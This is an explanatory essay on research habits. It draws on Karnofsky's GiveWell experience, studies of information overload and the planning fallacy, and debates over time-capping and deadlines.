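These figures are Karnofsky's guesses, based on how much he thinks he retains and his "perhaps unfair" impressions of other people. He limits them to non-experts reading books for a general audience, and accepts that skimming or reading is often best for experts. The percentages measure only how much of a book a reader retains, so someone could retain 25% of it and still believe a reviewer's mistake.

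About four years later, one reader complained that the essay had been a somewhat bad influence. The reader thought of the table whenever they were unsure about starting a long book, and eventually lost patience with the huge books they used to enjoy. As a result, they had probably engaged in depth with fewer independent thinkers. They did find it valuable to write out their own views on topics they cared about, but didn't credit the essay for that.

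### More information, the same accuracy

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk to a finance audience, the psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment on whether extra information improves judgment. He showed eight expert horse-racing handicappers, who predict race results, a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and its jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the 5 they would most want to know, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Using real data from 40 past races, with the names removed, they ranked the top five horses in each race four times, first with their chosen 5 variables, then with 10, 20 and 40. They also stated how confident they were each time.

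With five variables, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time, which was better than chance in races of ten horses. According to *Additional information*, a chapter on decision-making, they still picked 17% of winners when they had 40 variables. But they grew more confident, expecting to be right 19% of the time with five variables, 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40.

Individual results varied around the average, with two of the eight becoming more accurate, three becoming less accurate and three staying about the same. According to the extract from Slovic's talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), their rankings were also less consistent with more information when they judged the same race twice.

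Eight people are a small sample, but extra information also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy in three later experiments, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008).

Karnofsky's kind of research differs from handicapping. Slovic's experts had a fixed question and list of variables, and they had chosen the most useful variables first, so the later ones were bound to help less. They couldn't change the question, check where a number came from or look for something that wasn't on the list. GiveWell's staff did all of these things with bednets. The handicappers' situation is closer to that of a researcher who has already found the main evidence and keeps adding more of the same.

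Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) got a more encouraging result in a much larger study, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which analyzed almost 500,000 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people over three years. As information came in, the forecasters became more accurate, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. They were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and by 1 point when they had training and worked in teams. This isn't quite a test of doing more research, because the news itself changed as the events approached, which doesn't happen for a donor reading old trials of bednets.

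The Center for the Study of Intelligence offers a way to reconcile these results. Analysts' accuracy improves little when they learn more detail about factors they have already considered, or facts about factors with little influence. It improves when they correct the value of a factor that matters, or their understanding of how the factors fit together. For GiveWell, one more survey showing that most people sleep under their nets would have been extra detail, but discovering that mosquitoes in a charity's districts had become resistant to the insecticide would have changed a number the whole estimate depended on.

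## Keeping pace and finishing

In 2007 Karnofsky lost at least three weeks researching one sentence for GiveWell's website. He tells the story in "The Wicked Problem Experience", and warns that he reconstructed it from memory long afterwards and probably has some details wrong. GiveWell had already picked its top charity for saving lives in Africa, Population Services International, which promoted and distributed condoms and bednets. Karnofsky only had to write a page explaining what the recommendation meant.

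### One sentence on a web page

Karnofsky first wrote that GiveWell looked for the single charity that could save the most lives per dollar. But GiveWell hadn't found that charity, and he had no idea how to compare its candidates with cancer research. He tried the wording "prove rigorously" instead, then reread GiveWell's own page on its top choice. All the reports GiveWell had seen came from the charity itself, and neither the charity's sales figures nor its surveys conclusively showed an impact.

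Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell had emailed 107 organizations, heard back from 59, chosen 12 finalists and made a "largely aesthetic judgment" among them. After a year of work, he couldn't see why anyone would want to read this account.

His next idea was that the top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. This was worth saying, but it implied that the 48 charities that hadn't taken part lacked such evidence, and nobody had checked them all. He started going through their websites and finished six in the first hour, so the whole job would take eight hours. A December 2007 note by the Center for International Private Enterprise (CIPE, 2007) also gives the figures 107 and 59, which differ by 48, so he has the count right. The hours and weeks come from his memory.

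Then he reached a water charity with a map of its wells and references to research on whether wells save lives. To decide whether that counted as evidence, he had to read the research. Two weeks later he had read a lot of bad papers about wells, iron supplements and community health workers, and had finished only ten more charities. He was a third of the way through and on course to take six weeks in total. He decided to speed up and finish within a week, but by the end of that week he was 60% of the way through.

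His first estimate failed because the charities were so different. A website with nothing on it took ten minutes, while one that cited research could take days. Even the six-week figure was too low, because it included the easy first hour. Excluding that hour, he was finishing five charities a week, so the other 32 would have taken over six more weeks. If he worked at an even pace, he could have seen this after one week, with about 11 charities done and more than seven weeks to go.

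If Karnofsky had estimated that the check would take seven weeks, he might have asked whether the sentence needed it. He could have written "Of the 59 charities that replied, these gave us the best evidence of impact", which makes no claim about the other 48. That would also have been worth telling donors, because after years of looking for charities with evidence of impact and finding none, he now had two or three. Karnofsky himself concludes that he could have avoided the detour by rephrasing a sentence.

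Donors would still have wanted to know whether one of the 48 was better, but the websites were a poor place to find out. According to *Year 1*, a review of its work to April 2008, GiveWell offered grants to get answers that charities' public materials didn't contain.

### Noticing sooner

In "Useful Vices for Wicked Problems", Karnofsky recommends several ways for researchers to interrupt themselves. He advises against flow, the complete absorption that many people hope for in their work, and credits Cotra with the point. Someone absorbed in papers about wells, for example, is unlikely to stop and ask why wells matter.

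Karnofsky wants researchers to write a complete outline as soon as possible after they start learning about a topic. It should state each point they expect to show, the kind of evidence they will use and the conclusion that follows. Ideally someone else reads it and agrees that the piece would be valuable if every point held up. The outline is a guess and should keep changing. When a point fails, he advises revising the whole plan before researching that point further. In 2007 this would have meant adding a line such as "none of the other 48 charities has good evidence on its website", and then asking whether the page was worth writing without it.

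He also recommends constantly re-estimating the finish date from the pace so far, rather than from the date the researcher wants or originally promised. People often examine their first two or three subquestions very closely without noticing that the whole project would take years at that pace.

But Karnofsky's own writing habits show that a projection can be far off. When he drafts a 15-page document, he often spends seven hours on the first page, including five failing to write anything, and four hours on the other 14 pages. Projecting from the first page would give an estimate of 105 hours for a draft that takes 11. Here the early work is unusually hard, whereas with the websites it was unusually easy. A projection is reliable only to the extent that the remaining work resembles the finished work, so a researcher has to consider what kind of work is left as well as how much.

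Unwritten sections make this harder. Cotra suggests never leaving a "[to do]" at a difficult point, and instead immediately writing the shortest version of it based on what one already believes. A gap leaves a task of unknown size for later, when the writer may barely remember the point, or may find it indefensible after building other sections on it. If the short version seems good enough on rereading, Karnofsky leaves it alone. That test depends on the writer noticing what is missing, and people who have seen only half the evidence are bad at this.

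A colleague may notice more, so Karnofsky suggests contacting one constantly, ideally someone who knows the topic and has done similar work. The investigator might say that an argument looks weak, ask whether a point deserves a deep investigation, or admit to dreading the next section for no clear reason. The colleague is less attached to the plan and is more likely to ask how long such work usually takes than to ask for a heroic effort. People find it uncomfortable to admit that they can't deliver what they promised, so Karnofsky wants managers to be nonjudgmental when they do. He also recommends imagining an outsider who interrupts with comments.

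At GiveWell, the colleague was his co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, who always wanted to be much less thorough. Karnofsky thinks he ended up three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he himself had planned, which made him three times faster. He calls this a nice compromise, but he can't know whether Hassenfeld's version would have served donors nearly as well.

Hassenfeld didn't prevent the 2007 detour. Karnofsky described the page to him that morning, and Hassenfeld approved of it. When Karnofsky tried to write the idea down, he found that it had worked in conversation because they shared premises that other readers didn't. A colleague who has worked on the project from the start can judge how long a task should take, but an outsider is more useful for testing whether a claim makes sense.

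### Deadlines and catching up

The page was part of a bigger project that was also running late. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld felt they had to launch by Thanksgiving 2007 with recommendations for five causes: saving lives in Africa, global poverty, and early childhood care, education and job opportunities in the United States. As the date approached, they worked through the night and cut huge amounts of planned content, moving much of it to their lists of questions for further investigation. Eventually they gave up on releasing recommendations for all five causes and hoped to finish one.

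They missed that target too. Karnofsky remembers the research on saving lives in Africa going up on December 6, and the post announcing it, GiveWell's *2 things WAY more exciting than a blog post* (2007), has readers' comments from that day. The global poverty research followed soon after. The founders hoped to publish their research on the three American causes in January, but he believes it came out around May. In October, GiveWell (2007) had written that its reviews for one of the five causes were already in draft and would be public in a couple of weeks.

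Karnofsky blames the missed deadlines on "having no idea how much work was ahead of us", not on a lack of effort. GiveWell later added the overly ambitious deadlines of June to November 2007 to its public list of mistakes.

Karnofsky still thinks researchers should have deadlines, because without them people do everything in far too much depth and lack the pressure to cut and reframe. But if they take pride in meeting a date based on a wild guess, missing it can send them into a spiral of shame. So early in a project, he treats a deadline as a "deadline to have a better deadline". For example, a researcher who guesses July 1 should be able to say by then that a third of the subquestions are done and the rest would take until September 1. If that is too late, the researcher cuts the project down. He thinks the hardest part is usually over by the time anyone can reliably say how long the rest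 will take.

Under this approach, GiveWell's founders could have set a date in, say, September to decide how many causes they could finish. Instead, they made that decision only when they were already working through the night.

Starting with fewer causes would have had a drawback, though. GiveWell's *Don't take our breadth away* (2008) admits that the founders "bit off more than we could chew" and had awarded only three of five planned grants on time, but it also argues for covering even more causes the next year. In August 2007 its author was most excited about American schools. After learning a little about all five causes, the author ranked schools last and global health first. If GiveWell had chosen one cause in advance to meet its deadline, it might have chosen schools.

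Deadlines became easier to set once GiveWell had done the same work several times. In 2012 it missed a November 1 deadline, which it attributed to not starting work on a new top charity, GiveDirectly, until mid-September. It planned to consider possible top charities on July 1 the following year. By 2016 it aimed to publish before Thanksgiving every year.

Karnofsky is "basically totally against" heroic efforts by researchers to catch up when they fall behind. The schedule may have been impossible from the start, so a sprint can leave them exhausted and still far from done. The next task may also look frightening because it is a bad idea. In his week of sprinting through websites, he got through about 13 charities, compared with five a week before, but the work was unnecessary and he still didn't finish.

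Karnofsky compares steady work to jogging. He aims to make at least a bit of progress on 95% of days and in every week, which allows about 18 empty days a year. He considers this hard because researchers have to keep interrupting themselves to check that they aren't spiraling or going down an unproductive rabbit hole. He also thinks that early in a project, more than a few hours of solid work a day is often unrealistic. He particularly warns people who feel morally obliged to be as productive as possible to plan on normal working hours, distractions and plenty of vacation, like other productive people in similar work. He bases this advice on his own experience and that of colleagues, and offers no comparison with researchers who sprint.

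### How well people predict when they will finish

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their honors theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, which is 64% longer. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as possible. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met them.

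Students who expected to take longer generally did, so the predictions did contain information. Someone who keeps a record of past projects could therefore stretch a new estimate by the usual overrun. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on this research, suggests the even simpler method of asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one. That works only if there are similar projects. There are plenty for a thesis, but few for a question that changes as the researcher works on it.

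Buehler and his colleagues also tested whether thinking about the past helps people predict when they will finish. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, and asked when they would finish it. Students who received no special instructions predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Remembering past assignments made little difference by itself. Other students remembered past assignments, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of those without instructions. A typical prediction was still wrong by almost two days, but there were now enough overestimates to balance the underestimates.

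Buehler and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict when the students without instructions would finish. The outsiders' average guess was 8.5 days, which was more cautious than the students' own predictions but no more accurate. A colleague who asks "How long does this usually take you?" may therefore make a researcher less optimistic without making the predicted date much more reliable. Being less optimistic would still have helped GiveWell in 2007, because it had told people when to expect its grants.

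The study is less encouraging about another of Karnofsky's habits, setting "comically aggressive" early deadlines. He tells himself he will finish in about 30 hours when he knows even a first draft is months away, and he is ready to forgive himself when he fails. In the computer experiment, students with a one-week deadline finished in 4.3 days on average and those with two weeks took 9.1, so deadlines clearly affected when they worked. But the researchers had set those deadlines, and the students needed to meet them to get course credit. In another experiment, 81% of students with outside deadlines for their coursework met them, while only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. A date that Karnofsky is prepared to ignore looks more like a prediction than a deadline. He would probably answer that he doesn't set the date in order to meet it. Pretending he is nearly done makes him write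 down his key premises, which he says speeds him up a lot.

### Fixing the hours in advance

Another solution is to set a time limit and stop when it runs out. Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, does this at every stage. Its *The Importance of Time Capping* (2018) explains that any topic could take an hour or a PhD, and that without a limit people spend their time on what they find fun. A limit makes them decide beforehand how much a question matters compared with others. When the group was deciding which animals to help, it spent one to five hours on each of 15 short reports. If it had spent twice as long on each, it could have covered only seven animals. The extra depth would have improved each report, but the group needed only enough information to decide which animals to look at next.

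The essay adds that the first 10% of the effort often captures 90% of the value, but gives no data for this. Its argument about other ways to use the time is stronger. Five years of research on animals would almost certainly lead to better charities than one year. But the group could spend the other four years on other causes, and if each year produced two charities, that would add eight more.

The limits rise as the list of ideas shrinks, as Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* shows:

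| Stage | Ideas considered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rating | 200–350 | 2–12 minutes from each of two researchers |
| Sorting | About 60 | Up to 90 minutes each |
| Short report | About 15 | 5–10 hours each |
| Deep investigation | 5–10 | 700–900 hours in total |

The whole process, including preparation, takes roughly 1,500 to 1,700 hours, with about half of them spent on the last five to ten ideas. A weak idea that gets through the quick rating will be examined more closely later, but if the researchers wrongly reject a good idea after a few minutes, they may never find out.

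One researcher objected to time limits in a comment on Joey's *The importance of time capping*, a forum copy of the 2018 essay. The researcher had spent two days investigating whether the share of vegetarians and vegans in the United States was rising, concluded that it was, and planned to publish within a week. While writing, they noticed that some of the evidence conflicted. Resolving this took months and changed the conclusion, so a time limit would have meant publishing the wrong answer. The researcher now keeps going if an important piece of evidence changed their mind the day before, because another may well change it again.

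Cotra's forecast of transformative AI also went beyond its plan, and she thought this was right. She told 80,000 Hours that she gave herself until March 9, 2020, to write the public version, then spent most of January and half of February stressed about how to frame the model because of the flaw in her central question. A strict limit would have pushed her to publish with that flaw. But she also said there "definitely are rabbit holes", and that sometimes a writer should admit that an idea is fuzzy and move on.

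It helped her to replace the goal of getting the right number with one she could finish, which was to lay out the arguments and build a clear model that other people could put their own numbers into.

Time limits suit Charity Entrepreneurship because it compares many similar ideas, and an hour saved on one can go to another. Cotra had a single question, and her most valuable discovery was that she had asked it wrongly. Karnofsky's provisional deadline fits work like hers better, since the researcher must stop and justify the next stretch of work but doesn't have to publish.

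### Who should follow the advice

Karnofsky means this advice for careful people who set themselves impossible tasks and then punish themselves for missing the deadline. He would give most people very different advice. A careless writer could use this advice as an excuse to publish early.

Karnofsky offers no test for telling which group a researcher belongs to, and feeling well informed is no guide. The researcher's past work is probably a better guide. If critics keep raising strong objections that the researcher had never come across, the researcher needs to read more. If the work is always late and hardly any of the extra research affected the conclusion, his advice probably applies.

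The same person can make both mistakes at once. Soon after GiveWell paid its grant to Population Services International, somebody pointed out a malaria paper that its staff had evidently missed. GiveWell explained in a blog post, *Rethinking bednets*, that people who get fewer mosquito bites also develop less immunity, so nets might only delay some deaths from childhood to adulthood. The paper didn't show that nets were useless, and GiveWell planned to consider the paper if it returned to the cause. But Karnofsky had spent weeks reading about wells and iron supplements from charities GiveWell wasn't recommending, while nobody there had read a paper questioning one of the main programs of its top choice.
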